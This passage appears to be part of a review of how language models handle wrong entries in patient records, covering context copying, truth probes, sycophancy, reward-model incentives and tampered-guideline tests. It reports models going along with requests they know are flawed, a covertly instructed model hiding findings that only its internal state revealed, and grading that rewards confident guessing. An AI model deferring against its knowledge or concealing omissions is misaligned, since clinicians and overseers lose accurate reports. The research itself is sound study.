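The match depends on the label in front of the number, not on whether the number is correct. Clinicians usually want this, since a summary that replaced unexpected results with expected ones would be dangerous.

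Copying also makes a repeated error stand out less. If a second note repeats the 9.4, the model might give it a probability of 90%, and its surprisal would fall from 13.3 bits to 0.15.

### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

Copying competes with what the model learned in training. Researchers usually study this with simple facts, for instance by telling a model that London is the capital of Poland and then asking for Poland's capital. Following the text is sometimes right, because facts change after training ends and a user may have information that the training data lacked.

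In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence in front of each of 450 questions, many of them about obscure films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer between 97.6% and 99.1% of the time. When the models first answered the question themselves and then received the sentence as a new source that disagreed, the rate fell to about 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5. They held on to well-known facts more often than to obscure ones.

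Instructions had a larger effect. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested nearly always followed the false sentence when he told them to rely only on the document, but did so between 6% and 71% of the time when he told them to use their own knowledge. Clinical software often tells a model to rely only on the record, to prevent hallucination, and that instruction may also make the model less likely to contradict a wrong entry. The study has a single author and covers general facts. It also scored which answer a model gave, not whether the model mentioned the disagreement.

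Smaller models follow the context less uniformly. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran tests of this kind on 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion weights. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time. Larger models did so more often, partly because they had memorised more facts. But rewording the question could change the rate greatly, by 95 percentage points for Qwen3-14B. Post-training raised the rate in one family of models and lowered it in another. Because the results vary so much, a single test is a poor guide to how much a model will rely on a record in practice.

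When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models followed the context more often, typically by 19 points. Jeripity Venkata uses the same factor to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one study that changed only a name in a passage, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In another that used fluent passages written around the false claim, models accepted the claim about 96% of the time.

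If records work the same way, the kind of error matters. A misplaced decimal point in a creatinine result resembles the swapped name, because the urea, potassium and earlier creatinine results still fit the true value. A note from another patient is more like the fluent passage, because its symptoms, results and treatment agree with one another. The same is true of a false diagnosis that several clinicians have built on. Models would probably be more likely to reason from these errors than from a misplaced decimal point, although nobody seems to have compared the two kinds directly in clinical text.

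The mechanism behind these results does not point to a simple fix. Jeripity Venkata cites research that found some attention heads mainly use the context while others mainly recall stored facts, which suggests that developers might strengthen one group or weaken the other. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work in which heads switched roles when the conflict changed slightly. Their own analysis tracked which answer the model favoured at each layer and found that the two competing answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

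Facts about capitals are also an imperfect substitute for facts about patients. A model may have learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a note that contradicts this creates the kind of conflict these studies measure. But the model has no stored value for the man's creatinine. The 9.4 conflicts only with his other results and with general knowledge of how kidneys fail, so a model has to combine several facts to notice the conflict, instead of recalling one.

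*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match the supplied text when the facts change over time or are disputed. Medical knowledge also changes, so if this finding holds in medicine, a model might disregard a correct note based on new guidance but still use a mistyped number.

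### Rare findings and invented ones

The argument from the training objective concerns the words a model is likely to write. It doesn't show that models cannot distinguish real findings from fabricated ones, because a model can write as though an entry were true even if its internal activations contain information that it is wrong. Ye and colleagues report that, in models that had seen only correct solutions, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) detected about 60% of mistakes just after the model had begun to make them.

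Tsui's main experiment shows that language models often fail to correct errors they have the knowledge to correct. He placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text, and let the model continue. Across 14 models without long reasoning, the rate of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own text. At that rate, a model that recovered in 80 cases out of 100 when the error was in the user's message would recover in only about 28 when it was in its own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference.

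A patient record normally reaches the model as input, where Tsui's models were better at correcting errors. But his test questions were short and often contained little besides the error. In a chart of 17,000 words, about the mean length in the Pennsylvania data, the error is a tiny part of the text, and the user has asked about something else. A model that works in stages may also write a summary that includes the 9.4 and then calculate a dose from that summary. The error is then in the model's own text, where Tsui's models were less likely to correct it.

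The stronger conclusion is most nearly right for findings that don't exist, such as the invented Orrick-Velden sign. A model can recognise a fabricated name only if real names have left more of a trace in its weights, and rare ones may not have. Of the models that Jia and colleagues tested on "AVSS", only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could interpret it. Boston clinicians had written the phrase more than 10,000 times, but it was probably about as unfamiliar to most of these models as an invented one.

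Larger models do better at this. Among four versions of LLaMA trained on the same text, the smallest interpreted 54% of the abbreviations correctly and the largest 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training text is not public, got 96% right. A current model has probably learned most of the signs and syndromes described in the medical literature, but not the abbreviations that only one hospital uses.

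## Signs of truth and falsehood inside the model

When a model works out a dose from a creatinine of 9.4, it may have missed the conflict with the man's other results, or it may have detected the conflict and not mentioned it. The answer looks the same either way, but a model that misses the conflict needs more knowledge or better reasoning, whereas one that detects it only has to report it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes for every token at every layer.

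### How a probe works

Researchers start with a few hundred or a few thousand statements labelled true or false. They run each one through the model and save the activations from one layer at one position, often the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, that is a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fit a linear probe, which turns the list into a single score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

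Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. It does not change the language model. The researchers then test the probe on statements they left out of the fitting.

They usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

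A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of statements, but that information may not be about truth. If the false statements happened to be shorter, the probe could succeed by measuring length. The model may also not use the information when it answers. A low AUC is inconclusive too, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

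### How text prediction can produce a truth signal

Ravfogel and colleagues, who argue that models track truth because false statements tend to occur together, used a toy model to show how such tracking could work. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a share $\rho$ of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and use the result to predict the end of the second. With many possible attributes, this saves an average of

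$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per text. That is 1 bit if half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

A single-layer network does the check by subtraction. It produces the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the attribute given in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a list of small numbers, whereas the numbers stay large if they differ. The network then rescales every list to the same overall size, a standard step called normalisation. This enlarges whatever remains after a match, including the prediction for the second attribute, so that prediction is concentrated after a true pair and spread out after a false one. The rescaling also lets a linear probe detect the difference between true and false pairs.

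When 99% of the texts were true, the small models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples. When every text was true, the fully trained models never developed the signal.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B on statements about which language a person speaks. A probe separated true statements from false ones with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of true ones, made the correct completion 4.55 times less probable, enough to lower a probability of 90% to about 20%. When the researchers shifted one layer's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, the correct completion became more probable, even after false sentences. So the signal influences the output for simple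 facts. The researchers present their mechanism as one possible route, and "true" in their toy model means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training text.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers a different explanation, that models favour correct answers because they take less storage. One rule can cover all the correct answers to a type of problem, whereas the model has to memorise random errors one at a time. A consistent false rule would take about as much storage as the correct one, so the model would not favour either. But this explanation also implies that models should reject a false rule more strongly the more storage it needs, and the experiments did not show that.

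### One wrong entry among many true ones

If language models track truth as Ravfogel and colleagues propose, a single error in an otherwise accurate record should affect this tracking only weakly. Their figures for news articles imply that when one event in an article is false, the chance that another is also false is only about 4.3%.

The true statements around an error matter as well. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 text in 100 comes from an unreliable source where half of the statements are false, and that in all other texts 1 statement in 1,000 is false. After one false statement, the odds that the source is unreliable are

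$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 5$$

or 5 to 1. Each true statement then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.999, or about one half. Ten of them bring the odds down to about 1 to 200. A patient record contains far more than ten true statements, so a model that reasoned this way would take the record as reliable, wrong entry included.

The subtraction mechanism also needs a memorised fact to compare with the text, so it would miss the 9.4, because the model has no stored value for it. It would also miss another patient's misfiled note if everything in the note is medically ordinary.

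Even where the signal appears in these experiments, it makes the model less sure of the next fact. If the same happens with patient records, several obvious errors in a chart could worsen a model's answers about the correct entries without the model mentioning the errors.

A pilot experiment in *From Architecture to Output* (2026) fits the prediction that surrounding true text does little to protect a model from a false statement. The experiment placed one false line, about a capital city, a currency or a chemical symbol, in a nine-sentence text. Without the text, five small models each answered at least 20 of the 24 questions correctly. With it, four of them gave the false answer in 70 to 72 of 72 trials, and the fifth did so in 17. But the example prompt tells the model to answer only from the text, so the result partly measures how well the models follow instructions.

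### Neither true nor false

A probe with two outcomes has no good place for a finding that doesn't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third. If $K$ is what the model learned in training and $\phi$ is a statement, then

- $\phi$ is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a set threshold;
- $\phi$ is false for the model if $P(\text{not } \phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold;
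- $\phi$ is neither if both probabilities fall short.

The tests covered 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion weights and used three sets of statements, one of them medical. The medical set included true statements from a drug database, false ones such as "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina" (zolpidem is a sleeping pill), and statements about invented drugs and diseases, such as Alostat for "candigemia".

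Probes fitted only to true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as one or the other, even though the probes could abstain. A new probe did better on both the kind of statement it was fitted to and other kinds. It combines three classifiers, one each for true, false and invented statements, and examines every token instead of only the last. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, which suggests that a model does not represent falsehood simply as the absence of truth. Pushing the activations along the "true" direction also changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word.

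Suppose a note contains the claim that a raised "serum halvorase" (an invented test) confirms hepatitis. The right classification is "neither", because nothing in training supports or contradicts the claim. A claim about a real test newer than the training text would get the same classification. On a strict reading of the definition, every ordinary fact about a particular patient would too, including this man's creatinine, whether it is 0.94 or 9.4. The third state could therefore help a model notice unfamiliar terms, but it would not help it tell right values from wrong ones.

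It is also uncertain what the third classifier detects, because invented names such as "Staakess", from the set about cities, have unusual spellings that a probe might respond to. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further checks before anyone treats them as a good stand-in for what models don't know.

### Known and unknown names

Other researchers have looked for signals of familiarity without first labelling statements. They decompose activations into features, which are directions that each tend to become active for a recognisable kind of input. In 2025 Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported that some features in Google's Gemma 2 models became active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not. Strengthening the "unknown" features made a model decline to answer questions about famous people or films, while strengthening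 the "known" features made it invent details about unfamiliar names.

Anthropic described a similar arrangement in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the same year. The model declined to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppressed the refusal. An invented person's name did not activate those features, so the model replied that it didn't know. When a name was familiar but the model lacked the requested fact, the features could still suppress the refusal, and the model then made up an answer.

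These findings suggest that a model asked "What is halvorase?" might well respond that it has no information about the test. A doctor who asks for a summary of the chart, however, isn't asking what halvorase is, and the model can copy the name and the value without recalling anything about the test. The model might also treat an invented variant of a real test, such as "troponin K", as familiar because of its first word. The experiments used names of people, films and places, so applying the findings to medical terms is a guess.

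### A model that always answered yes

The 9.4 is suspicious because it fits badly with other entries, so a test of whether one statement follows from others is closer to the problem than a test of stored facts. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from lists of premises. Of 1,200 conclusions, half were valid, and half contained one change of meaning, such as an added "not" or a swapped name. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50.0%. A probe on the model's activations was right in 89.8% of cases, with an AUC of 0.964, on types of argument the probe had not been trained on.

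An altered conclusion may sound odd by itself, so the probe could have succeeded without using the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing them. The AUC fell only to 0.817, and it was 0.828 with premises from a different problem, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. But some false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, and these sounded just as natural. For those, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

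In a second task, a statement's plausibility gave no clue to whether it was true. The model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid, then a statement of where the ant ended up. Every false position was the true end of some other path. A probe scored exactly 0.500 without the moves. With them, it scored 0.704 for paths of two or three moves, but only 0.581 for paths of four to six, which the model apparently could not follow.

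Most of the gap in the logic task came from a bias towards answering "yes". Before it answers, the model gives both "yes" and "no" a score. The difference between these scores ranked valid conclusions above altered ones with an AUC of 0.887, but "yes" had the higher score on every trial. Changing one number, the score difference required to answer "yes", raised accuracy to 81.0%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. The version of the model without post-training had the same bias, so training for agreeable answers did not create it.

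The gap was also smaller in larger models. A version with 4 billion weights answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 95.0% for its probe. This is evidence against the idea that large models' answers routinely hide much of what the models compute, at least when the prompt directly requests a verdict. A request for a dose does not call for a verdict, and the answer has no yes-or-no cut-off that could be adjusted.

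### What else a probe may be reading

Properties other than plausibility can also be mistaken for truth. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a classifier that reached an AUC of 0.731 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The classifier had picked up on writing style, because the truthful answers were longer and more hedged.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from models that read chest X-rays. Many images of a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors insert to treat it. For one model, Lingshu, a probe for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.786, which fell to 0.598 when the positive images showed no drain. The probe reached 0.851 on another collection of X-rays, so the drain did not fully explain its performance. A probe for wrong laboratory values could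 similarly learn to respond to the word "repeat", which clinicians write when they already doubt a result.

Surrounding text can also make a truth probe unreliable. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted in one context ranked false statements above true ones in another, although a probe fitted to both contexts ranked them correctly. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that context changes the direction in which a model represents truth, and that these changes are only weakly related to the model's output probabilities. Since most statements in a patient's chart are surrounded by other text, a probe fitted to isolated sentences might fail on them.

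### Whether the signal affects the answer

A signal that researchers can read may have little influence on what the model writes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examined hazards in clinical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe for hazards had an AUC of 0.982, but the model's answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second depends on a threshold, and part of the difference may come from a misplaced threshold like the one Villuri and colleagues found.

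Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, reports that four attempts to use this triage signal to change the model's behaviour failed, and describes a similar result for medical exam questions. In that experiment, a probe distinguished the errors Llama 3.1 8B made on questions it usually answered correctly from its other errors. The probe was 71.6% accurate, modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the same category. Liu then shifted the activations along such directions in 29 different ways, on 1,273 questions, and the answers did not improve. Removing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing random directions did no harm. The signal therefore seems to overlap with the computation that produces the answer, which makes it hard to adjust separately. Similar shifts did work in the experiments of Ravfogel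 and colleagues and of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, but the model only had to complete a simple fact in those experiments.

A readable signal can also be weaker than a settled judgement. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) analysed 29 errors by the model Minerva-7B. The correct answer was among the ten highest-ranked words at some point inside the network in 25 of them, but it ranked first in only five. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found both the correct result and the model's wrong one in the same activations. In such cases the network seems to contain several candidate answers and to output a wrong one.

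### The lack of studies on patient records

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's activations distinguish wrong entries in patient records from correct ones. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) studied a related problem by covertly instructing Gemma-3 to leave out disease findings in medical tasks. A judge that could not see the input detected the tampering in 49 of 50 text cases from a description of the model's internal state, but in only 2 of 50 from the model's answer. This result may not extend to errors in patient records, because the model was following an instruction and a mistyped value does not give one.

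*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) is the closest work on medical truth. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto took 500 questions from US medical licensing exams, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in several styles, including the shorthand of clinical notes. Probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights had an average AUC of 0.775 on the textbook style. The AUC was about 0.10 lower in the other styles, and clinical notes were the hardest for all four models. On questions from Indian entrance exams, it fell by 0.21, to little better than chance. The probes also tended to classify correct sentences containing a negation as false, which would be a serious weakness in notes full of phrases such as "no chest pain".

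For the two larger models, Mishra and colleagues did about as well without a probe, by measuring the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. They included that question in every prompt, so the results don't show whether the same signal forms when a doctor asks for a dose and nobody has raised the possibility of an error.

It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to larger models. Apart from Anthropic's work on its own model, nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion weights, because outsiders cannot read the activations of the leading commercial systems. Larger models may represent conflicts between entries more clearly. The gap between what a probe can detect and what the model answers when asked may also be smaller, as in the logic task.

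## Deference to the request and to clinical wording

A doctor who asks a model "What dose should he have?" is asking for a number of milligrams, and a reply that first questions the patient's creatinine value departs from that request. The model may therefore leave a conflict between entries unmentioned because of how the doctor worded the question, even if it would find the conflict when asked to look. The style of the record may also make the model less likely to question it, since a hospital note reads as if it were written by someone who knows the patient.

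### False premises and sycophancy

A false premise is something untrue that a question takes for granted. If a patient doesn't have kidney failure, "How far should I cut the dose for his kidney failure?" has a false premise. So does "Do I really need to cut the dose for his kidney failure?", and answering yes or no wouldn't correct it. "What dose should he have?" doesn't mention kidney failure, but if the record wrongly lists it, the false premise comes in through the record, because the doctor assumes that what the model reads there is true.

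Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. A model can accept a false premise without being sycophantic, for example because it never learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin. It can also be sycophantic when the question is sound, by abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. To demonstrate sycophancy, researchers therefore have to show that the model had the relevant knowledge. The term fits the creatinine case rather awkwardly, because the doctor has expressed no opinion about the 9.4, may not have seen it, and would certainly want to know that it is wrong. A model that works out a dose from it is going along with the form of the request, not with anything the doctor believes.

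When a patient's question rests on a false premise, doctors often answer a different question. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 examples from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply to patients, about 3% of the exchanges screened. In one illustration, similar to the creatinine case, a patient whose smart ring showed a resting heart rate of 20 overnight asks about a chest workup. The physician replies that the reading can't be accurate, because a patient with that heart rate would be unresponsive. The language model's reply describes the rate as dangerously low and suggests going to an emergency room.

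Sambara and colleagues scored five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on whether a reply corrected the user's false assumption and whether it still answered the original question. They found that models often answered the original question even when they had detected the problem with it. For example, when a 67-year-old woman on insulin asked how to remove a splinter from a red toe, GPT-5 warned her not to try if the toe was red, then gave her steps for doing it.

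Their standard may be too strict for a model that advises doctors. A reply that gave a dose "if the 9.4 is correct" and asked for a repeat test first could count as accepting the false premise, yet a doctor might find it the most useful reply. The collection also contained only questions that needed correcting, so a model that objected to everything would score well.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported worse results for seven older models, tested on 585 questions with false premises about cancer. In one question, someone asks what to expect after their mother's companions told her that nobody treats advanced lymphoma, though doctors can cure some cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, fully correcting 27.2% of the premises, and GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. These rates are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that one of three models had already failed. In their preliminary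 study, cancer specialists had rated GPT-4-Turbo's replies to 25 real questions above those of two other models and of social workers, yet it corrected only 15.4% of the false premises in *Cancer-Myth*. This comparison is more informative than the low rates alone, and it suggests that a model's good answers to ordinary questions are a poor guide to how it handles flawed ones.

How firmly the user states a premise also affects whether a model accepts it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) varied how strongly a question assumed a health claim. Stronger assumptions made three of the four systems agree considerably more often, whether the claim was true or false, which suggests a general readiness to agree more than a lack of knowledge. The systems agreed with 23% to 32% of false claims already in circulation,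 but with 49% to 55% of claims the researchers had made up. These systems are now very old, but the difference still makes sense, because training text may contain rebuttals of a well-known myth and cannot contain any of a newly invented claim.

### Requests that contradict what a model knows

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested for sycophancy in the strict sense. They chose 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, and asked five models to write a letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. The request is illogical because both names refer to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. The group's earlier work had found that all five models could match these names almost perfectly, so ignorance of the names doesn't explain the results.

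GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B did so for 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but only 21 of the 50.

Changing the prompt had a large effect. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When they also told the models to recall how the brand and generic names were related, both GPT models rejected 47 and gave the correct reason. With the combined prompt, Llama 3 8B rejected 33 requests without identifying the flaw, compared with 1 before, so it may have responded to the permission to refuse without noticing what was wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall. A reminder therefore can't be written for a decimal error that no one has noticed.

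The researchers then trained two of the models further on 300 examples of illogical requests paired with good refusals. When tested on cancer drugs that were not in those examples, GPT-4o mini went from rejecting 12 of 100 requests to rejecting all 100, and it gave the correct reason in 79 cases. Llama 3 8B went from rejecting 30 to rejecting 99, and gave the correct reason in 70. Both models also became more likely to reject illogical requests about singers, writers and places with two names, and their scores on ten general and medical tests barely changed.

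But the retrained models also rejected some sensible requests. Of 20 requests they should have fulfilled, such as letters about real drug recalls, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance, because the models explained their refusals. It would be a poor one where flawed requests are rare. If 1 request in 100 had a false premise, and a model rejected all of those and a quarter of the rest, only about 4% of its rejections would be justified. The model would probably reject less than a quarter of ordinary requests, since the 20 test requests resembled the illogical ones.

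These results show that a model can fulfil a request even when it has the knowledge to reject it, and that modest changes can change this behaviour. They apply only partly to the creatinine case. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a request for a persuasive letter may encourage compliance in a way that a clinical question does not. The false premise also contradicted a single memorised fact, whereas a model has to combine several record entries to find a reason to doubt the creatinine value of 9.4.

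### How preferences become rewards

Chen and colleagues attribute this compliance to post-training that puts helpfulness ahead of accuracy. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

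If people choose answer A in 70% of comparisons, the scores end up about 0.85 apart. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best compromise between the two is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability of an answer before this training, $\pi$ is the probability afterwards, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

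Suppose answer A gives a dose straight away and answer B asks for a repeat test first. The model initially gives B 5% of the time. If 70% of raters prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.5 (both figures are illustrative), the odds in favour of A rise from 19 to 1 to about 103 to 1, and B falls to about 1%. A moderate preference among raters can nearly eliminate an already uncommon behaviour. If 70% preferred B instead, its share would rise to about 22%.

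Whether preference training discourages flagging depends on what raters notice. A rater who doesn't look up the earlier creatinine results sees the answer that uses the wrong value as helpful and the one that questions it as stalling. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. A clinician who had the whole chart open and spotted the decimal error would presumably choose the answer that mentioned it.

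Post-training is unlikely to be the only cause. The very small model that answered yes to every logic question in Villuri and colleagues' experiments already had this bias before any post-training.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers also judge their models by standard tests, whose scoring may discourage expressions of doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucination, but it applies to any uncertain answer. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model whose best guess has a probability $p$ of being correct scores $p$ points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting doubt, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

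They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth making only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to lose 1 point by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. At 95% it can expect to gain half a point.

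This argument better explains why a model might not withhold an answer than why it wouldn't mention a doubt. If a test asks for a dose and the grader checks only the number, a model that gives no dose until the creatinine is repeated gets no marks. A model that gives the expected number and adds that the creatinine looks wrong still gets full marks, so the scoring neither rewards nor penalizes the remark. The argument also concerns incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring systems to measure the difference.

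### Answer keys for unanswerable questions

Developers can also use a test's answers as training rewards, so mistakes in the answer key may affect how a model behaves. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, the medical calculation test that treats unmentioned findings as absent or normal. The test's creators had used GPT-3.5 to match patient notes with calculators and GPT-4 to extract the values. Scripts then calculated the answers from those values.

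The auditors had Gemini 2.5 Pro review each of the 1,047 test answers five times. For 279 answers (26.6%), it found a likely error in at least four reviews. A physician checked seven of these and agreed with the criticism every time, but he had chosen them himself from his own specialty, so the total is largely one model's judgement. In a second stage, Gemini worked out the answers without seeing the originals, which gave a similar estimate of 27.3%.

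One of the errors came from reasoning from wrong data. GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, a blood protein, which produced an albumin level that no patient could have. The script still used it to calculate an answer, which went into the key. Another question asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The key contained a number when it should have said that the correction doesn't apply.

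In the audit's training experiment, the model wrote several answers to each question. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the sodium question. Two happen to match the number in the key, five give other numbers, and one explains that the correction doesn't apply. The average score is 0.25, so training reinforces the two matching answers and discourages the correct explanation along with the five wrong numbers.

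Only a minority of the errors are of this kind. Gemini reached an answer for 887 questions in the second stage. It classified 66 of them as impossible to answer, and its answers to another 220 differed from the key.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the original answers and another on the recomputed ones. They tested both on 50 questions that physicians had answered independently, chosen because the original and recomputed answers differed so much. Accuracy rose from 28% to 38.4% with the original answers and to 51.9% with the recomputed ones. On all 887 questions, graded against the recomputed answers, the gap was 8.7 percentage points. The experiment shows that a faulty answer key makes a model less accurate, but not how much of the harm came from rewarding answers to unanswerable questions, because most of the faulty answers were simply wrong numbers.

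### Discharge notes and forum posts

Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues examined the effect of wording and apparent source in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from their institution, Mount Sinai, they used three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios that physicians wrote and validated.

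Accounts of the study's size conflict. The press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts, but Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* both give 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The percentages below come from the accounts with the larger numbers.

According to Dennstädt, with neutral wording the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit myths. The prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, so a request worded as if the note were correct can't explain the high figure for discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this as ordinary medical advice.

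The researchers also presented each claim with ten kinds of faulty argument. When the prompt stated that many people supported a claim, acceptance across all the material fell from nearly a third to about an eighth. Two arguments raised acceptance: that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim, and that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences. These two made little difference for the Reddit myths.

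Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes in the press release that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between discharge notes and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the two contained different claims. Reddit myths circulate widely, so training text probably includes rebuttals of them. The discharge notes contained false recommendations that physicians had made up for the study. Many sounded harmless, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a blood test, and each was a single line in a long document. The physician-written scenarios also fit Klang's explanation poorly, because they were clinical in content but the models accepted few of their false claims. The tests with different arguments are better evidence, because they changed only the framing of each claim.

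Acceptance also varied greatly between models. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted fewer than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and some models trained specifically for medicine did much worse. All the models Dennstädt names are well behind the current leaders, so the averages probably overstate the problem for today's best systems. The false claims in the discharge notes were also general advice, not facts about a particular patient such as the creatinine of 9.4.

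### Altered guidelines

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested whether models can recognise a tampered medical guideline. The researchers gave 21 models 500 invented hospital cases. Each case came with two versions of a guideline excerpt, one authentic and one with a harmful or misleading change, and the models had to choose the more trustworthy one. They chose correctly 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

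The order of the two versions had more influence than their content. The models chose the first version 72.7% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of cases when the authentic version came first, but in only 36.7% when the altered version did. A model that chose the first version at the same rate but ignored the content would have scored 72.7% and 27.3%. The content therefore improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points in either order.

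When the altered version had a label marking a guideline as outdated, models chose it only 11.9% of the time. When the change was a missing drug warning, they chose the altered version 61.7% of the time. This suggests that they relied more on surface signs of reliability than on medical content. The figures for individual changes need caution, however, because they add up to 12,002 choices and the models made only 10,500. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two versions as equivalent in its explanation.

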